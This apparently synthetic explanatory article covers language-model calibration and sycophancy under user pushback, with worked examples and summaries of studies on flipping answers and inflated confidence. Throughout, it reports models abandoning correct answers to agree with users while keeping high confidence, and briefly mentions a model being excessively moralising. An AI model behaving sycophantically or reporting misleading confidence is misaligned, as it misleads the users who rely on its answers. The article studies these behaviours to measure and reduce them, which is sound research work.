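# Multicalibration and sycophancy: keeping a language model's confidence accurate under user pushback

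## Calibration, sycophancy and why an average can mislead

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. A language model's confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that its current answer is correct. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of its answers with confidence 0.70 are correct. People and software use confidence to decide whether to accept an answer or check it.

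Conversation makes it harder for a language model's confidence to match its accuracy. When users dispute answers, propose their own or claim to be certain, models tend to move towards the user's view by more than the user's message justifies as evidence. Researchers call this sycophancy. Overall calibration requires confidence to match accuracy only on average, so a model can be calibrated across all its conversations and still be badly overconfident in those where a user has objected. Multicalibration, a stricter standard that grew out of research on algorithmic fairness, requires calibration within chosen groups of cases as well as overall. It is an open question whether multicalibration across kinds of conversation can keep a model's confidence accurate when users disagree.

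### Where a confidence number comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the most direct kind of confidence. For a prompt $q$ and an answer made up of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_k$,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q)\cdot P(w_2 \mid q, w_1)\cdots P(w_k \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}).$$

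The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $k$-th root, where $k$ is the number of tokens. This number requires almost no extra computation, but it measures how likely the model is to produce an exact string, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability of a single answer.

The prompt can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users and downstream software see only the generated text, so they rely on stated confidence and verbal hedges. A variant called P(True) gives the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and measures the probability of the reply "True".

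A probe is a small separate classifier, often a logistic regression, that uses the model's internal activations instead of its output to predict whether the answer is correct. Researchers fit it on questions whose answers they already know. Running it requires access to the activations, which text-only commercial interfaces do not provide.

These signals can diverge within a single conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) recorded string likelihood, stated confidence, P(True) and a probe on the same transcripts before and after a user's follow-up message. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even where accuracy was flat or rising, while likelihood often rose on the same turns. A claim that a model stays calibrated under disagreement is therefore incomplete if it leaves out which signal was measured.

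### Measuring calibration

Written out, calibration requires that for every confidence level $p$ that occurs,

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

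$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.10 means confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The value depends somewhat on the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify.

Language models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Probes can be much better calibrated. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions and found that the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. For Qwen3-14B on the trivia set that supplied the probe's training questions,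 the ECE was 0.015 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a smaller gap for a forecasting model, with an ECE of 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence, but that model was also overconfident: predictions with a stated confidence of 0.93 were correct only 70% of the time. Comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence are less reliable because, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the choice of measurement can change which looks better, even for identical answers.

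Part of the problem arises in training. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, can be remarkably well calibrated when researchers measure its confidence by sampling many answers. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning which turns it into an assistant systematically breaks this calibration. Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

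The other common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between each confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. The score mixes two things, and a little algebra separates them. Take all the answers with confidence $p$, and let $a_p$ be the fraction of them that are correct. The correct ones each contribute $(1-p)^2$ and the wrong ones $p^2$, so their average is

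$$a_p(1-p)^2 + (1-a_p)p^2 = (p-a_p)^2 + a_p(1-a_p).$$

Averaged over all confidence levels, the Brier score is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared calibration error, which is closely related to ECE, except that ECE averages the gaps without squaring them. The second is the variation in outcomes that the confidence leaves unexplained, which is large when answers with the same confidence are a mix of right and wrong. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a model with a lower Brier score than another may still be less well calibrated.

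The reverse can also happen, and it matters more here. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, consider a confidence function that ignores the question and always outputs the model's overall accuracy. Its calibration error is exactly zero, so its Brier score comes entirely from the second term, but it can't be used to tell a good answer from a bad one.

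### Sycophancy and pushback

Pushback is any user message that disputes the model's answer, doubts it or offers an alternative. The model may keep its answer or flip, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only some flips are sycophantic, because an objection can be good evidence. For example, a pharmacist who disputes a dosage probably has a reason. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) treat an opinion as information that a rational agent would weigh. They measure how far a model's stated probabilities shift when the opinion comes from a third party and when the same opinion comes from the user, and count any extra shift toward the user's opinion as sycophantic.

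*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), the standard early study, tested five assistants of the time by asking factual questions and then replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. The study traced part of the cause to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and training steers the assistant towards responses that this model scores highly. In 15,000 such comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful responses, and optimising against the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, so the data support only the claim that this training contributes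 to sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light optimisation against a learned reward increases agreement with users' false beliefs when, among the base model's responses, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints, mostly small models at successive stages of training. Every base model already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. The tendency to drop a stated answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint after assistant training.

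*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's expressed support for a claim moves with the user's apparent belief when the user supplies no new evidence. A score of 20 means that the model moves about a fifth as far as the user. In August 2026, flagship models scored from roughly zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2) on conversational prompts. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. The same model can therefore be almost free of sycophancy in conversation but plainly sycophantic when given a task.

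*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that most confidence signals derive from the model's answer. A message that biases the answer may therefore also bias the estimate of its reliability.

### A perfect average with two wrong halves

Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations and every final answer gets confidence 0.70. In 500 of them the user never objects, and 450 of the final answers are correct. In the other 500 the user pushes back, and 250 of the final answers are correct.

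| Conversations | Correct | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence is | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 without pushback | 450 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 too low | 0.13 |
| 500 with pushback | 250 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 too high | 0.29 |
| All 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.70 | exact | 0.21 |

Overall calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero, but the confidence is wrong by 20 points in every conversation. This happens because the two errors have opposite signs and cancel in the average.

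The Brier score reflects the loss, but readers can see this only if they know what to compare the score with. If the model gave 0.90 without pushback and 0.50 with it, calibration would again be perfect, and the score would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap (0.20²). On its own, 0.21 looks unremarkable, because it is also the expected score for 1,000 questions that each have a 70% chance of a correct answer.

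Rescaling the confidence number can't repair the two halves either. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, the common remedies for miscalibration, map each confidence value to another, so they replace 0.70 with the same number in both halves. A repair also needs some fact about the conversation as an input.

The example exaggerates, because real models spread their confidence over many values, but this kind of cancellation does occur. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for hidden regions of over- and underconfidence in twelve base models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard question sets and underconfidence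 on easy ones. These studies show that averages can hide opposite errors in language models, but neither involved pushback, so they don't show how much of this happens when users disagree.

The 50% in the table also shouldn't be read as a measure of sycophancy. Users may object more often when the model's first answer is wrong or the question is hard, and then accuracy would be lower in the half where they object even if the model never gave way. Calibration only requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy, whatever the cause of the errors.

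Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group in a chosen collection, at every confidence level, even where the groups overlap. If the groups are "the user pushed back" and "the user did not", a constant confidence of 0.70 fails this test and the pair 0.90 and 0.50 passes.

### Accurate confidence, a steady answer and an informed user

A model that passes that test would still get 250 of the 500 disputed answers wrong. If it would have got 450 of those questions right without pushback, then pushback has reduced the number of correct answers by 200, and correcting the confidence number restores none of them. The user can learn from the corrected number that an answer given after an objection, whether the model kept it or changed it, has about a 50% chance of being right. That is useful, but it does not help the model keep its correct answers under pushback.

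A model that never changes its answer never caves to pushback, but it also never accepts a valid correction. Yao and colleagues observe that assistant-trained models hold their answers more firmly, which makes their errors harder to correct just as it makes their correct answers harder to overturn with bad suggestions. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had no space to finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. When they had room to reason, the two effects were separable, and self-correction became the larger one. Even a model that yields only to good objections could be poorly calibrated, since it could be right 90% of the time and assign 0.99 confidence to every answer.

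Whether the user ends up misled also depends on the wording of the reply. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined responses to false assertions in five languages and found that models tend to bury the correction in affirmative and indirect phrasing. The structure and phrasing of the correction were related to how well it changed people's beliefs. Botas and colleagues give a human example, in which an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail tells a hopeful boss that it "might not work out but there is still hope". An accurate probability printed beside that sentence would contradict it, but the boss could easily act on the sentence instead.

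## What pushback does to accuracy and confidence

Pushback can change a model's answer, its confidence, or both. Accuracy rises if more answers go from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and falls if the reverse happens. Calibration also depends on the model's confidence in each answer, including the answers that didn't change. When a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, a drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 gives the user a reason to check the new answer, whereas confidence that stays at 0.9 does not.

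*PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, records enough detail to count the four outcomes for 22 models. Each model received 1,302 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge, twice in separate conversations. The first prompt contained only the question, and the second added a claim by a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, who was confident that an incorrect option was correct. "Before" and "after" here mean without and with that claim.

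| Model | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 238 | 701 | 1 | 362 | 72% to 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 548 | 366 | 11 | 377 | 70% to 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,072 | 84 | 12 | 134 | 89% to 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 969 | 42 | 20 | 271 | 78% to 76% |
| GPT-5 | 1,191 | 10 | 14 | 87 | 92% to 93% |

Accuracy misses some changes of answer. GPT-4 got 362 questions wrong both with and without the expert's false claim, and on 222 of them it switched from another wrong answer to the expert's. The follow rate, which is the share of answers that match the false claim, can overstate the claim's effect. It was 80% for GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 gave 35 of its 47 matching answers without the claim too. The claim therefore moved GPT-5 to the expert's answer on at most 12 of 1,302 questions.

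The "wrong, then right" column is nearly empty because every claim was false. A model that ignored all users would do very well on this test, so the test doesn't measure whether GPT-5 accepts good corrections.

### When the user is sometimes right

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* covers both cases. The researchers asked each question with no suggestion, with a correct suggestion and with a randomly chosen wrong one, and mixed the results to imitate users who are right 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of the time. As in the expert test, the suggestion was part of the prompt, so the model had not yet answered when it saw the suggestion. One task used 3,900 difficult questions on logic and academic subjects. The other used 800 unfinished dialogues and asked a yes-or-no question about how each would end, such as whether both sides of a negotiation would be satisfied.

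| Task | Model | No suggestion | All suggestions wrong | All suggestions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 17% | 93% |
| Forecasting | Mistral 7B | 51% | 11% | 92% |
| Forecasting | Qwen2 72B | 55% | 34% | 73% |
| Question answering | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 42% | 78% |
| Question answering | Gemma 2 9B | 59% | 39% | 89% |
| Question answering | Mixtral 8x22B | 55% | 48% | 85% |

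Wrong suggestions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 45 points in forecasting and 16 in question answering. The researchers suspect that the drop is larger in forecasting because even a perfect reader of the dialogue could not be sure how it ends. The number of options may matter too. In a yes-or-no forecast, a wrong suggestion is the only alternative to the right answer, while many of the academic questions have ten options, and a random wrong one may be easy to reject.

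These figures also give a rough break-even point, which is how often users must be right for their suggestions not to lower a model's overall accuracy. In forecasting, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell 45 points when the suggestion was wrong and rose 31 when it was right, so its break-even point is about 59%, or 45/(45 + 31). In question answering, the break-even point is about 45% for Llama and only 19% for Mixtral 8x22B. Users who were right on a quarter of the questions raised Mixtral's accuracy slightly, from 55% to 57%. Suggestions from fairly unreliable users can therefore raise overall accuracy, although they also change many right answers to wrong ones.

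Hedging by the user made little difference. Some suggestions included the sentence "I am about 80% sure I am correct", some said 20%, and some gave no figure. When every suggestion was wrong, going from 80% to 20% reduced the loss of accuracy in question answering by only two to three points. In forecasting, it reduced the loss by nearly three points for Qwen2 72B and not at all for Mistral 7B. A user who is 20% sure of "yes" in a yes-or-no forecast is in effect 80% sure of "no", so the hedged suggestion was evidence for the right answer, yet Llama 3.1 8B still lost 47 points.

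Readers could not easily have spotted this from the model's explanations. In a small check with six graduate students, only 1.5% of Qwen2's explanations mentioned that the user had suggested an answer, and explanations written after a wrong suggestion were about as convincing as the rest. A confidence score might reveal the user's influence when the explanation doesn't.

### Confidence after an objection

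Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measure calibration at each turn of a conversation. Their measure, ECE@T, is the ordinary ECE computed only over the answers that models give at turn $T$. Turn 1 is the first answer, before the user has objected.

The diagnostic experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and NQ (real search queries). After each first answer, the researchers sent an objection drawn at random from eight types, including a mild "Are you certain about that?", an insult, an appeal to what most people think, and a proposed alternative answer. They measured the model's confidence by the likelihood it assigned to its answer, adjusted for length but not rescaled.

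Expected calibration error rose by about 20 percentage points on TriviaQA, 14 on SciQ and 10 on NQ from the first turn to the second. The error was overconfidence, because far more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right and confidence did not fall to match. Of the conversations in which confidence rose after the objection, an average of 23.7% had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers reported the best-calibrated of five random seeds, so a typical run was probably somewhat worse.

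On TriviaQA, Llama's ECE was 6.4% at the first turn and 26.4% at the second. Pooled over all turns of conversations with up to five turns, it was 9.4%. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would think Llama's confidence was tolerably well calibrated.

Pushback harmed calibration more for some models and confidence signals than for others. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the ECE of stated confidence rose from 22% to 42%. For Gemma 2 9B on NQ, it barely changed, but it was already 48% before pushback. On average across the existing methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, ECE rose by about ten points for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and by three for Gemma 2 9B.

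The researchers also computed the likelihood of answers from later turns as if each were a reply to the original question alone, with the conversation removed. With this scoring, ECE rose by no more than 1.1 points between the first and second turns for any of the three models. The replacement answers were often wrong, but their likelihood given only the question was low enough to reflect that. The conversation had inflated their likelihood, probably because likelihood measures how probable a string is in its context, and words that the model or the user has already used become more probable.

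The expert-claim test gives a similar result for a much larger model. By default, Çelebi and colleagues fit their rescaling of confidence on prompts without the false claim and apply it to prompts with the claim. GPT-4 adopted the expert's wrong answer on 80% of questions, with an average confidence of 95% in those answers. Its average confidence across all questions was therefore at least 76%, while its accuracy was 18%. Without the claim, its confidence in correct answers averaged 87%.

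Their paper also reports an apparent improvement in calibration, but the improved figure seems to measure how sure the model was of its answers, whether or not they were correct. When GPT-4 switches from a right answer to the expert's wrong one, its reported ECE improves from 0.102 to 0.044. Every answer in this group is wrong after the switch, so ECE should equal the average confidence, which should be near 0.95. The published value is instead close to one minus the average confidence.

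### Why the Brier score can improve after a suggestion

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with these findings. In forecasting, Brier scores were lower, and so better, when users made suggestions. With confidence measured by token likelihood, the score fell from 0.286 to 0.186 when every suggestion was wrong and from 0.276 to 0.142 when every suggestion was right. In question answering, it stayed at 0.234 when every suggestion was wrong and fell from 0.259 to 0.157 when every suggestion was right. The researchers concluded that confidence estimates are generally robust to suggestions.

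The part of the Brier score that measures variation in outcomes explains most of this. A model that follows its users is consistently right or wrong depending on whether they are, so its outcomes vary less within each case. Without a suggestion, 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts were correct, which gives a variation term of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. With wrong suggestions, only 17% were correct, and the term fell to 0.17 × 0.83, or about 0.14. It became easier to predict whether an answer was correct because far more of the answers were wrong.

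But calibration improves only if confidence moves towards the new accuracy, and the experiment's setup helped it to do so. The researchers passed the raw signals through Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a logistic curve from the signal to the probability that the answer is correct. They define the measure with this curve held fixed, so that only the model's signal changes. According to the caption to the forecasting results, however, they retrained the method each time they changed the proportion of correct suggestions. A curve fitted to data from users who are always wrong will give low confidence because most of the labels are "incorrect", even if the model's own signal doesn't indicate that the answer is likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues used raw likelihoods in their diagnostic experiment, so their model's confidence was not adjusted in this way.

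Even the refitted confidence may have been poorly calibrated. The Brier score for forecasts made without any suggestion shifted between 0.256 and 0.286 depending on how often users were right in the other conversations. That makes sense if a single curve served both kinds of conversation, and a rough calculation supports this reading. Across the four forecasting models, average accuracy was 56% without a suggestion and 20% with a wrong one, or 38% overall. If every forecast had simply received a confidence of 0.38, the Brier scores would have been

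$$\begin{aligned}\text{no suggestion:}\quad & 0.56 \times 0.44 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.28,\\ \text{wrong suggestion:}\quad & 0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.19.\end{aligned}$$

The reported Brier scores were 0.27 to 0.29 when users said nothing and 0.19 to 0.21 when they made a wrong suggestion, depending on the confidence signal. These scores match what nearly constant confidence would produce. The match does not prove that confidence was nearly constant, but the paper also reports that ordinary Platt scaling explained at most 1.4% of the variance in correctness on the forecasting task. If confidence was nearly constant, it was about 18 points too low when users said nothing and 18 points too high when they made a wrong suggestion, even though the Brier score was better in the second case. SyRoUP, the correction the same researchers propose, adds the type of suggestion as an input to the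 Platt scaling curve.

The two sets of results are compatible. Someone with labelled conversations from the same mix of users can often predict how frequently a sycophantic model will be right, but the model's own confidence can be badly wrong, whether it is left unadjusted or scaled on conversations without pushback.

### Which features of the message matter

Different messages with the same content can have very different effects. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, varied only the wording of a user's opinion and compared nudges towards an answer with matching nudges away from it. Their score is

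$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{nudge towards it})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{nudge away from it})},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of zero means that the direction of the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model gave the answer ten times as often when the user favoured it.

One study tested six models on moral disputes from Reddit, comparisons between two written answers, and contested yes-or-no questions. It scored how much more often a model gave an answer when the user nudged it towards that answer. On the moral disputes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average score of 0.13, meaning it gave the nudged answer about 1.3 times as often, and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or about 3.3 times. Scores generally rose as users went from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain", and nudges phrased as imperatives shifted answers most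 consistently. When Llama 4 Scout compared written answers, its score under imperatives climbed from 0.28 at low certainty to 1.83 at high certainty, while nudges phrased as questions left it close to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved slightly against the user on the contested questions, most of all when the user sounded certain.

The largest scores need some caution. Mistral's peak of 5.97 corresponds to a ratio of nearly a million, which 500 prompts can't produce. It arises when the model never gives the answer under the opposite nudge, which leaves only the constant of one millionth in the denominator. The tasks also have no correct answers, so the scores measure how far users move a model, not its accuracy or calibration.

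Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran controlled experiments on similar features in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). According to Bhalla and Gligorić, models in these experiments were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more so again when the statement was in the first person. The evidence on claimed expertise is less settled. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites Anagnostidis and Bulian, who found that a source's authority affected how easily models gave way, and Wang and colleagues, who found that user opinions could override a model's knowledge whatever expertise the user claimed.

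Comparisons like these are easy to get wrong because changing one feature of a message often changes another. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found an example in SycEval, a benchmark that had reported more sycophancy when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterward. At the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, the user names an alternative answer in the early objection but only says that the model is wrong in the late one. They wrote a late objection that also names an answer, and tested three small open models in five combinations of model and task format.

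Objections that named an answer raised the follow rate by 14 to 49 points across the five models. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three models, which gave way less when the objection came first. It did not reverse in Qwen3-4B.

A pooled follow rate would count corrections as failures, so the breakdown by outcome is more revealing. On multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly, naming a wrong alternative raised the share of wrong final answers from 18.5% to 43.5%. On questions it had got wrong, naming the right answer raised the share of corrections from 12.1% to 77.8%. Qwen3-4B was far more selective. Naming the right answer raised its corrections from 13.8% to 42.4%, but its rate of right-to-wrong flips stayed at 1 or 2% when a wrong answer was named.

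The position of the formatting instruction can also affect how a model responds to pushback. Benchmarks often include an instruction to reply briefly so that software can grade the answer. Moving SycEval's instruction, unchanged, from the objection to the original question cut Llama 3.1 8B's right-to-wrong flips on free-form questions from 54.7% to 42.8% and hardly changed its corrections. The move had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B's overall rate of giving way.

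Whether the user's message names an answer also matters when comparing the calibration studies. Every suggestion in the forecasting and expert-claim experiments named an answer, but Zhang and colleagues used eight objections, only one of which did. Differences between the results may come from this, from the timing of the message, or from the rescaling of confidence, and no experiment so far separates all three.

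### Repeated objections and newer models

A medical study of ten models suggests that pushback is a problem for newer models too, even though a false expert claim had only a small effect on GPT-5. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose 897 clinical cases and to answer 1,000 biomedical research questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe". They then objected four times in the same conversation, first with mild confusion, then with a restated misconception, a personal anecdote and finally open scepticism about the AI's advice. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model kept its original position throughout.

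| Model | Research questions, after 1 objection | After 4 | Diagnoses, after 1 objection | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% | 50% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 17% | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 9% | 84% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 16% | 44% | 16% |

GPT-5 changed its answer on 38% of the research questions after a single mild expression of confusion. Most models abandoned correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Over the four objections, GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its initially correct answers and 68% of its initially incorrect ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model more likely to abandon an incorrect answer.

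These numbers probably overstate the harm. The researchers counted any change of position as sycophancy, including corrections, and did not check whether the model later returned to its original position. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the ten models tested, both wrote the objections and judged whether the position had changed. The researchers also counted a move from "yes" to "maybe" as a flip, although it may only reflect lower confidence in the same view. Kim and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it. If many of those answers were wrong, that would help explain why wrong answers seemed harder to change.

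Still, the contrast with the expert-claim test is too large to dismiss. GPT-5's answers hardly changed when a false claim came with the question, yet it gave up most of its answers when a user kept objecting after it had replied. Because the questions and the timing both differed, the two studies don't show how much repetition alone contributes. The effect of question format is also unclear. Most models in the medical study gave up their answers more readily on the research questions, which had fixed options, than on the open-ended diagnoses. However, Çelebi and colleagues found that GPT-5's answer matched the false claim on 14% of 100 open-ended science questions, compared with 4% on the multiple-choice test, though its overall accuracy did not fall. The science questions were also harder. Without the claim, GPT-5 got 58% of them right, compared with 92% in multiple choice.

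Developers have reported progress since then. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more of its replies are excessively discouraging or moralising. Botas and colleagues measured a near-zero conversational score for Claude Fable 5, which fits that trend. These findings cover what models say to users, but not whether their confidence stays accurate when they give way to pushback.

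Evidence on that second point is much older. The calibration measurements after suggestions and objections come from open models released in 2024. For GPT-5, the main results of the expert-claim test list confidence data as unavailable, while an appendix gives shifts close to zero. Figures for two other 2025 models are clearer. The false claim lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 10 points and its average confidence in the correct option by 12. For the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, both fell by about 3 points. Accuracy and confidence would fall by similar amounts if the probability simply moved from the old answer to the new one, without any added doubt about the new answer.

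## How much a model should update when a user disagrees

Users who know something about a subject object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so their objections should lower the model's confidence, by an amount that depends on how often such users are right. A model that ignored every objection would never be sycophantic, but its confidence would be wrong whenever objections carry information about whether its answers are correct.

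### Bayes' rule for a disagreement

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. The model has answered A and the user says B. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{user says } B)}{P(B \mid \text{user says } B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{user says } B \mid A \text{ is true})}{P(\text{user says } B \mid B \text{ is true})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the model's odds before the user spoke. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how often such a user says B when B is wrong with how often they say it when B is right.

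Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the user says B 70% of the time when B is true and 30% of the time when A is true. If the user says B, the odds of A fall to 4 × 0.30/0.70, or about 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71/2.71, or about 0.63. The model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. It should give more weight to a user who is better at telling A from B, and no weight to one who says B equally often whichever is true.

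| User says B when B is true | User says B when A is true | Odds of A to B afterwards | Probability of A | Best answer and its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.00 | 0.80 | A, 0.80 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.71 | 0.63 | A, 0.63 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.21 | 0.17 | B, 0.83 |

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the user is equally reliable whichever one is correct. When the user disagrees with the model, the user's answer becomes the more probable one exactly when the user's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. A model that is 80% confident should therefore keep its answer if the user is right 70% of the time, and switch if the user is right 95% of the time.

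Counting cases gives the same result as the formula. Suppose that over 1,000 questions like this one, A is right on 800 and B on 200. A user who is right 70% of the time wrongly says B on 240 of the 800 and rightly says B on 140 of the 200. That makes 380 disputes, and the model's answer, A, is correct in 240 of them, or 63%. In the other 620 conversations the user agrees with the model, which is correct in 560, or 90%. A model that ignored users and always gave A a probability of 0.80 would not be sycophantic and would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would be 17 points overconfident in disputes and 10 points underconfident when the user agreed.

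The likelihood ratio should reflect only the new evidence in a message. If the 70% user says B four times, and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, the last three messages add no evidence and confidence should stay at 0.63. A model that treated all four messages as independent evidence would multiply its odds by 3/7 four times and end at 0.12. The four objections in Kim and colleagues' medical study also contained little new evidence, but GPT-5 abandoned more and more of its answers as the objections continued.

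### When the user only asks "are you sure?"

The same rule applies when a user only expresses doubt. The update then depends on how often users ask "are you sure?" after right answers and after wrong ones. If they ask after 20% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the odds in the example fall from 4 to 2.67, and confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.73. If they ask equally often after both, confidence stays at 0.80.

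A user who only asks "Are you sure?" names no alternative, so the question raises the probability of every other answer, relative to the model's, by the same factor. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 and each of four alternatives 0.05. An alternative becomes more likely than the model's answer only if users question wrong answers more than 16 times as often as right ones. The question should therefore often lower the model's confidence a little, but seldom change its answer by itself. It may also prompt the model to recheck its work, and if the model finds a mistake, it can reasonably change its answer on that evidence.

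This makes some sycophancy experiments harder to interpret. When researchers send the same challenge after every answer, as Sharma and colleagues did, the challenge carries no information within the experiment about whether the answer is right. The ideal update is therefore zero, but the model isn't given that information. In Çelebi and colleagues' test, every expert was wrong, although it usually makes sense to listen to experts outside the test. How much a model should update depends on its users, and a benchmark uses an artificial mix of them.

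### Too much weight on criticism, and on its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested models in almost the same situation as the worked example. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers took its confidence from the probabilities of the two answer tokens, rescaled to fit its accuracy. In a second prompt, they gave Gemma made-up advice presented as coming from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, opposed it, or was concealed. The prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

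When its first answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to disagreement. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule when the adviser disagreed, but only 1.10 times as far when the adviser agreed. If an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, a model should change its answer only if its confidence is below 0.60, but Gemma changed most answers with confidence below 0.92. When the adviser's accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance, the threshold was still 0.77.

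Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. Its confidence in that answer was 0.21 too high even when the prompt hid the adviser's answer and so gave it no new information. When the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma no longer favored it. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that, after an objection, likelihoods were much better calibrated if the conversation was removed before scoring.

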